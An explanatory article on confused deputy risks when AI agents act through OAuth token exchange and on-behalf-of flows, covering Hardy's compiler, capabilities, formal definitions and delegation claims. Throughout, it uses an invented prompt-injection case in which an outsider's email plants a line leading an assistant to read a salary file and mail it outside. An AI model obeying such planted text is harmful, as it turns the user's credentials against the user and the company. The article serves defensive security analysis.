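# Confused deputy risks when AI agents act on a user's behalf through on-behalf-of and token-exchange flows

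## How an agent comes to act with a user's authority

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its authority for a party that lacks it. The term comes from Norm Hardy's story of a compiler that overwrote a billing file for a user who had no right to change it. The problem has returned with AI agents, meaning language models that choose and make calls to tools, together with the software that runs them. Companies connect agents to mail, documents and business systems using credentials that carry an employee's name. These credentials come from OAuth, the standard by which one application gets limited access to another on a user's behalf, and from two protocols built on it, token exchange (standardized by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 8693) and Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow. A service that receives such a credential treats the request as a valid one in the employee's name,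 but the credential does not show whether the employee wanted it.

The example used throughout is invented. Alice can read 20,000 messages and 50,000 files at her company and can send mail to anyone. Her assistant, an AI agent, has approval to read mail, read files and send mail. She asks it to summarize today's 12 messages. One is from Mallory, an outsider with no account at the company and no right to see any of its data.

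### Roles, tokens and consent

Applications once accessed a user's data by asking for the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this caused. Applications had to store the password, typically in clear text, and gained far broader access than they needed. The user could revoke one application's access only by changing the password, which revoked access for all the others too. OAuth gives the application its own credential and defines four roles. The user, whom Hardt calls the resource owner, grants access. The client is the application that makes requests with the user's authorization. The resource server holds the data or performs the action. The authorization server signs the user in, obtains approval and issues the credential. In the simplest arrangement, Alice is the user, her assistant is the client, the company's mail service and file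 store are resource servers, and its sign-in service is the authorization server.

The client sends Alice's browser to the authorization server with its own identifier and a list of the permissions it wants. Alice signs in there, so the client never handles her password. She then approves the list, and the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code, for which Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most. The client authenticates itself and trades the code for an access token, a credential that the resource server accepts as proof of authorization. It may also receive a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens when the old one expires, even if Alice is not present.

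Microsoft's platform, like most of the agent tooling discussed here, uses bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party possessing it can use in every way that any other holder can. The sender puts the token in a request header after the word "Bearer" and doesn't have to prove that it holds a cryptographic key. The resource server checks the token itself, so a thief with a copy gets the same response as the client.

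A token's scope and audience limit how it can be used. The scope is a list of named classes of action, such as reading mail. Each authorization server defines its own scope names and can grant less than the client asks for. In Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach mail, calendars and files in Microsoft's cloud, the names follow a pattern of resource, operation and constraint, as in Calendars.ReadWrite or Files.Read.All. The audience is the service for which the authorization server issued the token. Jones and Hardt describe an attack they call token redirect, in which an attacker takes a token meant for one resource server and presents it to another, which accepts it as if it had been issued for that server. A service can prevent this by rejecting tokens that name a different audience. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification of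 a common interface between agents and tools, requires a client to name the target server whenever it requests a token and requires the server to check that the token was meant for it.

Consent is the step at which someone, not always the user, approves the client's scopes. Microsoft says its sign-in service shows a consent prompt only if it finds no record of earlier consent. An administrator can consent for the whole organization, and the owner of a resource application can preauthorize a client so that users see no prompt. Users can consent to some broad permissions themselves. For example, Microsoft lists the version of Files.Read.All that works on a signed-in user's behalf as not needing an administrator's consent, although a company can set a stricter policy. Alice may therefore have approved her assistant months ago, or never. In either case, the approval covers a client and a list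 of scopes, not her specific request for a summary this morning.

### From a model's output to an authorized call

A language model produces text, and other software turns that text into action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes the usual cycle. The host, the program that runs the model, gives it a set of tool definitions. The model produces a structured call that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The host executes the call and returns the result, which may influence the model's next call.

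For Alice's request, the first call might be to a mail-listing tool, with today's date as the argument. The host finds the access token for Alice's mail and sends it to the mail service in a web request. The model never needs to see the token. The mail service checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, that its audience is the mail service and that its scope includes reading mail. The token passes these checks, so the service returns 12 messages. The host adds their text to the model's input, and the model writes the summary.

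None of those checks covers the reason for the call. Surapani and colleagues say the difficulty arises because the component that chooses the action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request can all be different. They conclude that a system should treat a model's output as a proposal that something else must still authorize. In the plain arrangement just described, the token check is the only such authorization, and the token would pass it for any message in the mailbox.

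Prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in content it reads, exploits this gap. An inbox is an easy place to plant them, because anyone who knows the address can write to it. Surapani and colleagues point out that a mailbox is both something the agent needs permission to read and a source of hostile text. Mallory's message might contain a line telling the assistant to find the file with the salary figures and mail it to an outside address. The model receives Alice's request and Mallory's line as text in the same context. If it acts on that line, it emits two more structured calls, one to read a file and one to send a message. The host attaches Alice's credentials to both, as it did for the first call, and both fall within scopes that the assistant holds, so Mallory doesn't need to steal a token or crack a password.

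### Whose identity the call carries

So far the assistant has dealt with the mail service directly, but companies often put another application in front of the assistant. Alice signs in to a chat application, which passes her request to the assistant, a separate service. The assistant is now a resource server to the chat application, and the token it receives has the assistant as its audience. It is also a client of the mail service and needs a credential to call that service. According to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, agents on Microsoft's platform must use this layering when they act for a signed-in user, because they cannot start an interactive sign-in themselves and must receive the user's token from a client application. The assistant can then call the mail service under any of three identities.

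An agent can use a service account, which is an identity of its own. OAuth supports this with the client credentials grant, in which the client authenticates as itself and no user takes part. Microsoft calls the result app-only access and notes that an application granted Files.Read.All this way can read any file in the organization. This works for Microsoft's examples of scheduled tasks and monitoring, where there is no user to act for. It is a poor fit for Alice's assistant because the file store would apply the service account's rights to every request, regardless of who made it. An intern who asked for the board minutes would get them unless the assistant's own code blocked the request. Microsoft also offers a variant in which the agent has a user account created for it, much like an employee's, but the agent still acts with its own rights rather than Alice's.

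A second option is for the assistant to forward the token from Alice's chat application unchanged. This takes the least work, but the token names the assistant as its audience, so the mail service will accept it only if it doesn't check the audience. A mail service that skips this check will also accept any token of Alice's that another service has received and reused. The security rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explicitly forbid forwarding a token this way, which they call token passthrough. They also require clients to say which server a token is for, but state that this binds the token to its audience only where the authorization server supports the feature.

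The third way is to exchange the user's token for a new one. The assistant sends Alice's token to the authorization server, proves its own identity and asks for a token to the mail service. The server issues the new token in Alice's name (she is its subject) for use at the mail service (its audience). The token may also name the assistant as the party acting for her (delegation), or it may name Alice alone (impersonation). Microsoft's instructions for interactive agents use this method. An administrator or user grants permissions, and the user signs in. The agent validates the token it receives, then uses the on-behalf-of flow to get further tokens for downstream services.

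Token exchange fixes the problem with forwarding, since each service receives a token meant for it. It also avoids the worst problem with using a service account, because access still depends on Alice's own rights. Most of what follows concerns exchanged tokens.

### What the assistant can do and what the task needs

We can describe how much authority such a token carries using three sets of single actions, such as reading one particular message.

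- **User authority (U)** is everything the user may do.
- **Granted scopes (G)** are everything the agent has approval to do for users.
- **Task authority (T)** is the least authority that the user's present request needs.

An agent's effective authority is what it can do with the token it holds. When the token represents a signed-in user, that authority is the overlap between the user's own rights and the permissions approved for the application, U ∩ G. In Microsoft's example, an application with Files.Read.All on behalf of a user named Tom can read every file in the organization that Tom can already read, and no others. When the agent uses a service account, its authority depends only on the account's rights, not on U.

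For Alice the sets look like this. The last row, also invented, adds something she can do herself that the assistant cannot.

| Action | U: Alice's rights | G: the assistant's approval | Effective authority, U ∩ G | T: today's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | 20,000 messages | Any mail the signed-in user can read | 20,000 messages | 12 messages |
| Read files | 50,000 files | Any file the signed-in user can read | 50,000 files | None |
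| Send mail | To anyone | To anyone, as the signed-in user | To anyone | None |
| Edit files | Files she owns | Not approved | None | None |

The task requires 12 of the 20,000 messages the assistant can access, or 0.06 percent, plus enough of the mailbox's index to identify which messages arrived today. It requires no files and no outgoing mail. The assistant's excess access therefore consists of the other 19,988 messages, 50,000 files and the ability to write to anyone as Alice. That is enough to carry out Mallory's planted line, which requires one file and one message.

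An administrator could follow Microsoft's advice on least privilege exactly and still leave the assistant with everything in the table's fourth column on a morning when it needs only 12 messages. Microsoft's version of the principle gives users and applications only the access "they require to perform their jobs", and a job is much larger than a task. Alice may want the assistant to find a contract next week and send it to a supplier, so all three scopes belong to its job. Microsoft's guidance on Graph similarly recommends that an application that both reads and updates a calendar request Calendars.ReadWrite, because it will eventually have to write.

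The administrator also could not easily have requested narrower permissions. Surapani and colleagues observe that ordinary scopes such as files.read cannot specify the purpose of a task, the relevant set of documents, a limit on the number of calls or an expiry when the work is done. A scope such as email.send likewise leaves out the recipient. Finer scopes would not be enough by themselves, because a server can look up U and G in the company's systems, but T exists only in Alice's sentence. A request like "summarize and send the report" states a goal, as the review notes, and the model that infers which operations the goal requires is also reading Mallory's message.

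G can also grow with use. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server that finds a token's scope too narrow should return an error naming the missing scopes, and the client should then request a new token for those scopes plus all the ones it requested before. This saves the client from having to keep asking the user to approve scopes it has dropped, but the rule includes no step for giving scopes up. If Alice approves file editing on Monday so that the assistant can correct a figure in a spreadsheet, the client will normally still hold that approval on Tuesday, when she only wants a summary of her mail.

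## What a confused deputy is

The assistant's spare authority matters only if someone other than Alice can direct its use. Hardy's short 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*, gives the standard example of how that happens. The example involves a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy called the story nearly true, with the inessential details changed.

### Hardy's compiler

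Tymshare kept its Fortran compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, Tymshare marked the compiler with a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX, a right customers did not have.

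Tymshare's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler held the license, and the compiler wrote debugging output over the bills. Hardy doesn't say whether the customer meant any harm, but the mechanism is the same either way.

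Hardy found problems with several versions of the obvious fix, which is to have the compiler check the output file's name. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write anywhere in SYSX, but the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. A rule against (SYSX)BILL alone would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy also noted that the statistics file, (SYSX)STAT, needs protection. Even if Tymshare had moved the bills or limited the compiler's license to the statistics file, a customer could still have wiped out the statistics by naming that file.

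Hardy argued that the debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when Tymshare added the license. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Similarly, each new clause in the operating system's rules that let programs open some class of files created holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

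Hardy concluded that the compiler had two sources of authority. The license gave it some rights, and the system also let it use the rights of whichever customer ran it. The compiler meant to use the license for statistics and the customer's rights for debugging output, but it could not tell the operating system which one a given request relied on. Hardy also saw a fault in using one mechanism to tell the compiler which file to write and another to authorize the write. The customer supplied the name (SYSX)BILL, the license supplied the permission, and nothing checked that they belonged together.

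Hardy briefly mentions what he calls the companion problem, the Trojan horse, which is a program that abuses the authority its user gives it by running it. A malicious compiler, for example, could have deleted every file the customer owned. Hardy's own case is the reverse, because the customer exploits the program's authority. An assistant that works only with Alice's token has no privileges of its own for anyone to exploit, but it can still misuse hers.

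### Choosing whose authority to use

Tymshare's first remedy was a new system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could then open the debugging file on the customer's authority alone, so a request for (SYSX)BILL would fail, as it should. The compiler could still use its license to write the statistics.

This is the closest precursor to acting on a user's behalf through OAuth. Suppose the assistant has both a service account and a token in Alice's name. If it sends her token with a request to read a file, it acts with her authority instead of the service account's, and the file store refuses anything she could not open herself.

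Hardy soon found the call insufficient. Some applications needed more than two authorities, and the system had kinds of authority that had nothing to do with files. He saw no obvious way to generalize the call, and the changes it required spread through the system. Agents quickly run into the first difficulty, the need for more than two authorities. In *Proof-of-Continuity*, a formal model of how authority passes along a chain of services, Gallo (2026) points out that an agent can hold its own service credentials, tokens from users and separate permissions for each tool at once. The agent's software has to choose correctly among them for each call it makes.

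Switching hats also doesn't protect against Trojan horses. A compiler wearing the customer's hat has all of the customer's rights, so it can still overwrite any file the customer owns. Likewise, Alice's token lets the assistant read all 20,000 of her messages.

### Access control lists, capabilities and ambient authority

Hardy thought the underlying fault lay in access lists, now usually called access control lists. Each list belongs to a resource, such as a file, and records who may do what with it. He favored capabilities instead. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and authorizes its use.

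*Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, explains the difference between access control lists and capabilities using a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. Each cell gives the permitted actions. An access control list is one column, kept with the resource, while a list of capabilities is one row, kept with the user or program. Since both record the same cells, many people had concluded that the two designs were equivalent.

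Miller and colleagues reply that the table leaves out how a program refers to a resource. Under access control lists, a program needs a separate name for the resource, such as a file name. Knowing the name gives no right to the file, so a customer can give a program the name of a file that the customer isn't allowed to access. In the kind of capability system they defend, the reference is itself the permission. They call this property "no designation without authority" and argue that no access-control-list system can have it.

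Miller and colleagues define ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. On Unix, a program that opens a file gives the file's name but no credential. The system looks up the rights of the account the program runs under and allows or refuses the request. Miller and colleagues compare this to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through. If people have to use keys instead, they must choose one, and they can remember what each key is for. This advantage is lost if they try every key until one works.

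The compiler's original license was ambient, meaning that it applied without the compiler selecting it. The hat-switching call fixed that by having the compiler select an authority, but file names were still passed separately from permissions. OAuth bearer tokens work in much the same way, since the client selects a token but separately names the message or file it wants. In an agent, the host attaches the token without the language model selecting it, so the authority is ambient for the model.

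Hardy's solution replaces file names with capabilities. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file and uses it to write statistics. The customer passes the compiler another capability, for the file that should receive debugging output, and the compiler uses that one to write the output. A customer who isn't allowed to write to (SYSX)BILL has no capability for that file to pass, so the compiler doesn't need to check anything.

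Hardy reported that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent access-list systems and performed very well. He gave no figures, and he was senior architect at Key Logic, which developed the capability system KeyKOS. He also warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes lost more from the combined disadvantages of both than they gained. That warning applies to company mail and file stores, which would keep their access lists beneath any capability layer built for agents.

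### A strict definition

Hardy explains how a program gets into this position but gives no test for recognizing other cases, which Gallo provides. Let (o, r) be a privilege, meaning an operation o on a resource r, and let Priv(x) be the set of privileges that x holds. A deputy d is a confused deputy with respect to a requester q when the four conditions in the table below hold for some privilege (o, r).

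The table applies them to Hardy's compiler and to an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026). In that example, a signed-in employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee is not allowed to see the human resources database, but the agent is, because it also does administrative work.

| Condition | Hardy's compiler | The salary request |
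|---|---|---|
| (o, r) ∉ Priv(q) | The customer may not write (SYSX)BILL | The employee may not read the database |
| (o, r) ∈ Priv(d) | The license covers every file in SYSX | The agent has access for administrative tasks |
| q sends d a request | The customer runs the compiler and names (SYSX)BILL for debugging output | "Show me all employee salaries" |
| d performs (o, r) as a consequence | The compiler overwrites the bills | The agent runs the query |

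Siu and colleagues say the agent should have acted with the employee's permissions, and an exchanged token has that effect. A privilege outside U is also outside U ∩ G, the token's effective authority, so the second condition fails. This protection holds only if the agent has no other credential for the database or never uses one for such a request.

None of the four conditions concerns what the deputy believes. Mark Miller, the first author of *Capability Myths Demolished*, has written that the attack, despite its name, has nothing to do with confusing the deputy. In *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, a 2019 mailing-list discussion, he gave "co-mingled authority problems" as another name, which is closer to Hardy's diagnosis.

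Taken literally, the four conditions cover too many cases. Running the compiler causes it to write to (SYSX)STAT, a file the customer has no right to write. All four conditions hold, yet the compiler is doing what Tymshare wanted. Gallo therefore refines the definition by asking what the requester was entitled to cause, which can differ from what the requester may do directly. For example, a payment service's customer has no access to the banking system but is entitled to cause a payment, so the service acts properly when it moves the money. The compiler records statistics for its own purposes, but it becomes a confused deputy when the request designates the target and the requester was not entitled to cause the action.

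Alan Karp, a capability researcher, made a similar distinction in *Permity*, another mailing-list thread, in reply to Nicol (2026). A visitor to a website has no permission to read the page's file on the server's disk, but has the authority to see its contents because the web server reads the file and displays it. Miller added that a confused deputy is one of many bugs in which a participant has more authority than intended. The definition therefore depends on somebody's intention. The company must decide who is entitled to learn salaries, and through which services, before anyone can apply the definition to the salary request.

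The statistics file also shows why checking the deputy's privileges cannot be enough. If a customer names (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file, the compiler writes to it for two reasons in a single run, once for Tymshare and once as a confused deputy. The program, the operation and the file are the same both times. Gallo proves in general that a rule that checks only whether the deputy has the privilege (o, r) must treat two such writes alike. Any rule that distinguishes them must consider what led to each write.

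In Gallo's proposal, each step carries a set of privileges that starts with the original request and can only shrink. If C₀ is the starting set and Cᵢ the set at step i, then Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, so a privilege missing from C₀ can never appear later. The guarantee covers only steps that the system attributes to the request. Gallo concedes that a program influenced by an attacker might present a step that belongs to the request as its own housekeeping, and leaves that problem to future work.

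Siu and colleagues' definition is narrower in that the requester must be an authenticated user. They classify planted instructions separately, as indirect prompt injection. Whether an injected agent is also a confused deputy depends largely on who counts as the requester.

### Whether capabilities prevent every attack

Capabilities defeat the attack on Hardy's compiler, but that doesn't mean they defeat every confused deputy attack. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) tests the broader claim with a small programming language. Each memory location r has an owner O(r), and an ordering ranks the parties by authority. Code running for party P may write to r only if P ≥ O(r). The access control version checks this when code tries to write, while the capability version acts earlier, preventing code from ever obtaining a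 write reference it isn't allowed to use.

They then define what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks. For every location that the attacker wants to change, at least one of two statements must be true:

- The location ends up with the same value whatever code the attacker runs.
- The attacker could have written that final value there directly.

If both are false, the attacker has influenced something outside its reach, and the program that made the write was the deputy. The definition covers only writes. Any code in the language may read through any read reference it has, so the results don't extend to leaks such as the salary query.

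The table lists four kinds of attack from the paper. A protected location is one that the attacker may not write.

| Attack | What the deputy does | What the attacker controls | Do capabilities alone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen target, as in Hardy's case | Writes its output wherever the caller directs | The location | Yes, because the attacker cannot obtain the reference |
| Value attack | Copies an open location into a protected one | The value | No |
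| Implicit influence | Writes 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a flag | The flag | No |
| Initial heap attack | Writes through a reference to a protected location that was already in memory | The value | No |

Rajani and colleagues compare the value attack to SQL injection, in which a web server passes hostile text into a database that the attacker cannot reach. An agent can be vulnerable to the value attack even if nobody plants an instruction. For example, if an assistant has a capability for only one spreadsheet and copies the totals from incoming invoices into it, anyone who sends an invoice chooses a number in that spreadsheet.

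Rajani and colleagues found conditions under which capabilities stop every attack in their language. The deputy's code must contain no write reference to a protected location that interests the attacker, and the memory must contain none when the program starts. The deputy then never obtains such a reference. The researchers call these conditions extremely strong and say that meeting them makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

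Under Rajani and colleagues' definition, even Hardy's repaired compiler is open to a confused deputy attack if the attacker cares about the statistics, because the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file. Its programmers would have to mark the code that writes statistics as "endorsed", which exempts it from the definition. The exemption is meant for code that accepts a caller's influence on purpose, such as code that bills a customer based on the size of the program the customer submits.

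The paper presents these results as a correction to Miller and colleagues, whose diagram of the argument seems to imply that capabilities rule the problem out. But in their text, Miller and colleagues say that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs, and that removing ambient authority helps deputies avoid confusion but doesn't guarantee that they will. They apply the phrase "simply cannot occur" only to the common case, in which a malicious party designates a resource that it may not access. Rajani and colleagues agree about that case, which is the first row of the table.

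The remaining disagreement is partly about the meaning of the term. Karp (2026), in *Confused deputy*, defined a confused deputy as one that uses its permissions on a resource designated by somebody else, when he asked other capability researchers to prove that the vulnerability is impossible in their systems. A value attack doesn't fit this definition because the attacker designates nothing. Gallo's refined definition also requires the request to designate the target. This narrower meaning is closer to Hardy's, but the spreadsheet's owner is left with wrong numbers under either definition.

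A capability system can also easily bring the original problem back. In the replies to Karp, William Leslie pointed out that a deputy can put its own capabilities in a table and let the client choose one. The client's choice then works like a file name. An agent tool has the same structure if it accepts a document identifier as text and looks up the matching capability itself. Miller answered that a deputy is safe if it uses only capabilities to designate things, but he called this a severe restriction that many normal deputies would not satisfy. He expected most of those deputies to be safe anyway, though this argument could not prove it.

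Karp (2025), in *Is this a confused deputy?*, described someone who keeps a file for each letter of the alphabet and adds each word to the files for the letters it contains. A separate service chooses which files to update, and a malicious service can choose the wrong one. Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether this was a confused deputy or just a service that its user should not have trusted. Karp proposed giving the service capabilities only for the files that match the word. Mike Stay replied that whoever issues those capabilities must still check that the word belongs in each file, and that capabilities won't help if the issuer forgets to check.

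Rajani and colleagues use provenance tracking to stop attacks that capabilities miss. It labels each value with the parties that influenced it, and the system refuses to write a value to a protected location if the attacker influenced that value. A version with less overhead tracks only direct copying and still needs some restrictions on the program. The full version also tracks influence through branches, such as the flag in the implicit influence attack, and Rajani and colleagues prove that it prevents all confused deputy attacks unconditionally. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) notes that "unconditionally" applies to their formal language and not to software in general.

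Full tracking also blocks some harmless programs. In the paper's ten worked examples, it blocks all five that contain an attack and two of the five that don't. It would probably block a larger share of an agent's harmless actions, because anything a language model writes may depend on everything it has read. Once Mallory's message is in the assistant's context, a strict system would have to treat every later output as influenced by her, including the summary that Alice asked for.

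## Delegation and impersonation in OAuth token exchange

When Alice's assistant calls a file service, the service receives only the request and the attached token, with no record of which messages influenced the model. How much the token reveals about the caller depends on the exchange that produced it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), published as RFC 8693, defines the standard form of that exchange.

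RFC 8693 covers a basic request and response, but it leaves the security properties of the tokens out of scope and sets no requirements for which parties should trust one another. Two authorization servers can therefore both follow the standard and give Alice's assistant very different tokens.

### The exchange request

Suppose Alice uses the chat application to ask her assistant to find a supplier's contract. To exchange the token that came with her request for one to the file service, the assistant sends the authorization server a web request with these parameters:

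| Parameter | Required? | What the assistant sends |
|---|---|---|
| grant_type | Yes | A fixed value that marks the request as a token exchange |
| subject_token | Yes | The token from the chat application, which names Alice |
| subject_token_type | Yes | "Access token" |
| actor_token | No | A token that names the assistant |
| actor_token_type | Only with an actor token | The type of that token |
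| resource | No | The file service's full address |
| audience | No | The file service's logical name, "file-service" |
| scope | No | files.read |
| requested_token_type | No | Nothing, which leaves the choice to the server |

The subject token represents the party for whom the client is making the request, here Alice. The actor token represents the party that will use the new token. The assistant would have obtained its actor token earlier by authenticating as itself.

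A client uses the resource and audience parameters to tell the authorization server where it intends to use the new token. The client can usually fill in the resource because it knows the address of the service it is about to call. It can use an audience only if it and the server already share a name for the service. The server can use either parameter to look up its policy for that service, and a client can list several of each. The scope parameter lists the permissions the client wants at those services.

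The authorization server validates the tokens and applies its own policy. If it approves the request, it returns the new token, the token's type and usually its lifetime. It must also list the new token's scopes if they differ from those the client requested. It normally issues no refresh token, but "OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange" (Jones et al.) allows one when the client, such as an assistant working through a backlog overnight, has to keep working after the user's original credential has expired.

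### The same call with two different tokens

Authorization servers often issue access tokens as JSON Web Tokens, which are signed lists of named values called claims. Here is the decoded content of a token with which the assistant impersonates Alice, using simplified names:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-sign-in",
  "aud": "file-service",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "files.read",
  "exp": 1791378000
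}
```

The claims give the issuer, the audience, the subject, the scope and the expiry time, which JSON Web Tokens count in seconds from the start of 1970. If the server chooses delegation, the token has one more claim:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-sign-in",
  "aud": "file-service",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "files.read",
  "exp": 1791378000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "assistant"
  }
}
```

The act claim identifies the actor, the party using the token on Alice's behalf. Jones and colleagues write that when A impersonates B, "A is B within the context of the rights authorized by the token". Under impersonation, the file service therefore cannot distinguish the assistant's requests from Alice's own. Under delegation, the assistant keeps a separate identity, and the service can identify it as Alice's representative.

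In practice the line between delegation and impersonation is less sharp, because a token without an act claim can still carry a client_id claim, which identifies the application that requested it. Many services treat that application as the actor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) calls this implicit delegation and explains where it fails. A company might register one client for a platform that runs fifty agents, and all of them would then share the same client_id. The client_id also becomes unreliable when a request passes through intermediate services or crosses into another organization. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), intended to get authorization servers and services to represent actors consistently.

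### How the agent's name gets into the token

In an appendix, Jones and colleagues state that delegation is impossible when a request has a subject token but no actor token. By that rule, an assistant that sends only Alice's token can get only an impersonation token. In their main worked example, a service authenticates with an identifier and a secret, sends only the user's token, and receives a token that names the user but no actor.

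Deployed software doesn't always follow the rule. *On-Behalf-Of Token Exchange*, the documentation for Auth0's commercial authorization server, describes an implementation of RFC 8693, not Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow. The requesting service sends no actor token but must authenticate, and Auth0 uses the authenticated identity to fill in the act claim. This makes sense because authentication already establishes who is making the request. McGuinness would also allow an act claim without an actor token if the client has authenticated and the server has some independent basis for the delegation, such as a consent record. A difference between the client's and user's identifiers would not be enough, since they differ in nearly every OAuth token.

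Sending an actor token doesn't guarantee delegation either. Jones and colleagues let the authorization server decide whether to issue a token that names both parties. The assistant could therefore identify itself and still receive a token that names only Alice. McGuinness would require the server to refuse the request if it cannot issue a token that names the actor.

The authorization server also needs to determine whether this assistant may act for Alice. The optional `may_act` claim can record that decision in advance. Alice's original token could contain `"may_act": {"sub": "assistant"}`, and the server could check the claim when the assistant presents her token for exchange. If a different agent obtained the token and tried to exchange it, the server would detect the mismatch in names. The check works for both delegation and impersonation.

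A may_act claim can identify a party but cannot limit what that party does. Jones and colleagues say that an expiry time or audience has no meaning inside this claim. The issuer therefore cannot use it to let the assistant act for Alice only until noon or only at the file service. Those limits have to come from the rest of the token or from the server's policy.

Longer chains of services produce nested act claims. Suppose the assistant passes Alice's request to a document-search service, which calls the file service. The search service exchanges the token it received from the assistant, and the new token contains:

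```json
"act": {
  "sub": "document-search",
  "act": {
    "sub": "assistant"
  }
}
```

The outermost name is the current actor, and the most deeply nested name is the earliest. Auth0 builds chains this way, with the application where the user signed in at the innermost level. Its documentation gives a limit of five levels, but the sample error message there gives a maximum of four.

Jones and colleagues require a service to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. Earlier actors in the chain are included only for information. The file service can log that the assistant started the chain, but it may not refuse the request for that reason.

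This matters if a company wants to keep the assistant away from payroll files, whether it requests them directly or through another service. In the example, the file service cannot enforce that rule without departing from the standard, which requires it to base its decision on the search service rather than the assistant. The authorization server still can, because the assistant is the current actor in the token that the search service presents for exchange. If the chain had one more service, the token presented for the last exchange would also list the assistant as an earlier actor.

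The restriction is defensible because, as McGuinness explains, the inner claims come from earlier authorization servers, and nobody re-signs them separately at each step. The final token's signature covers the whole chain, including any false name that entered earlier. McGuinness would still let a service use earlier actors in its own policy, but warns that such decisions generally rest on weaker evidence than decisions about the subject and the current actor.

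### What the act claim changes

The clearest benefit of delegation is a more accurate log. If the assistant follows Mallory's planted line and opens the salary file with the impersonation token, the file service's log shows that Alice opened it, and an investigator would probably start by questioning her. With the delegation token, the log shows that the assistant opened it for Alice. Mallory, who is neither the subject nor the actor, appears in neither log.

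The service can also apply rules to the agent. McGuinness recommends that it check the subject and the current actor as a pair. It would check that Alice has the permission, then that the assistant may use it for her, and reject the request if the second check is required but can't be completed. McGuinness also proposes a separate error, actor_unauthorized, for requests that fail because of the actor. The existing error for insufficient scope would prompt the client to request broader permissions, which wouldn't solve the problem and could give the agent more authority.

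The act claim doesn't reduce the assistant's authority by itself. Let U be the set of actions Alice may perform, G the set the assistant is approved to perform for users, and P the set the file service lets the assistant perform for Alice. With a delegation token, the assistant's effective authority is U ∩ G ∩ P. If the file service has no rule about the assistant, P excludes nothing and the effective authority is U ∩ G, the same as with impersonation.

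The table uses invented numbers to compare the two tokens shown earlier with two variants. Alice can read 50,000 files, including 1,000 in a payroll folder and 300 in a contracts folder. The file service defines a scope called contracts.read that covers only the contracts.

| Token | Scope | Service's rule for the assistant | Files the assistant can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | files.read | None, because the token doesn't identify it | 50,000 |
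| Delegation | files.read | None | 50,000 |
| Delegation | files.read | No payroll files | 49,000 |
| Impersonation | contracts.read | None, because the token doesn't identify it | 300 |

Alice's request needs one file. The token with the narrower scope, an impersonation token, comes closest to allowing only that. Jones and colleagues recommend scopes and short lifetimes to protect against abuse, whether the server uses delegation or impersonation. Auth0 bases an exchanged token's scopes on the user's roles and on an administrator's grant to the requesting service. The act claim records who is acting within those limits.

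According to McGuinness, a service that receives an act claim and ignores it can become a confused deputy. A malicious actor presents a token that names Alice, the service checks only Alice's rights, and the actor benefits from permissions she never meant it to use. Checking Alice and the actor together prevents this when the service has a rule against that actor.

The check does much less against Mallory's message. Alice and her assistant are a permitted pair whether the assistant is looking for the contract or following the planted line. A ban on payroll files would stop the assistant from opening the salary file if the company keeps salaries in its payroll files, but not from opening any of the other 49,000 files for Mallory.

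### What the standard leaves to deployments

Jones and colleagues let each authorization server decide whether to accept exchange requests from unauthenticated clients, but they warn that accepting them allows anyone with a stolen token to exchange it for others. Suppose a thief copies the token that the chat application sent to the assistant. The file service would reject it because its audience is the assistant. If the authorization server doesn't authenticate clients, however, the thief could exchange the token for one that the file service accepts, bypassing the audience check. Auth0 requires client authentication for this exchange. Authentication also lets a server decide which clients may act for which users, though the standard doesn't specify how it should decide.

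A client can also easily ask for more than it needs, because a request covers every listed scope at every listed service. Suppose the assistant has to read a contract in the file service and write a draft in the mail service, and both services use the scope names "read" and "write". If it asks for everything in one request, it is asking for

{read, write} × {files, mail},

which is four permissions. It needs two of them. The other two would let it change Alice's files and read her mail. In general, m scopes and n services give m × n combinations, although some mean nothing when services use distinct names such as files.read. Separate exchanges for the two services would avoid the excess. Jones and colleagues advise clients to be careful about how many services they list, and they provide an error code with which a server can reject a request that covers too many.

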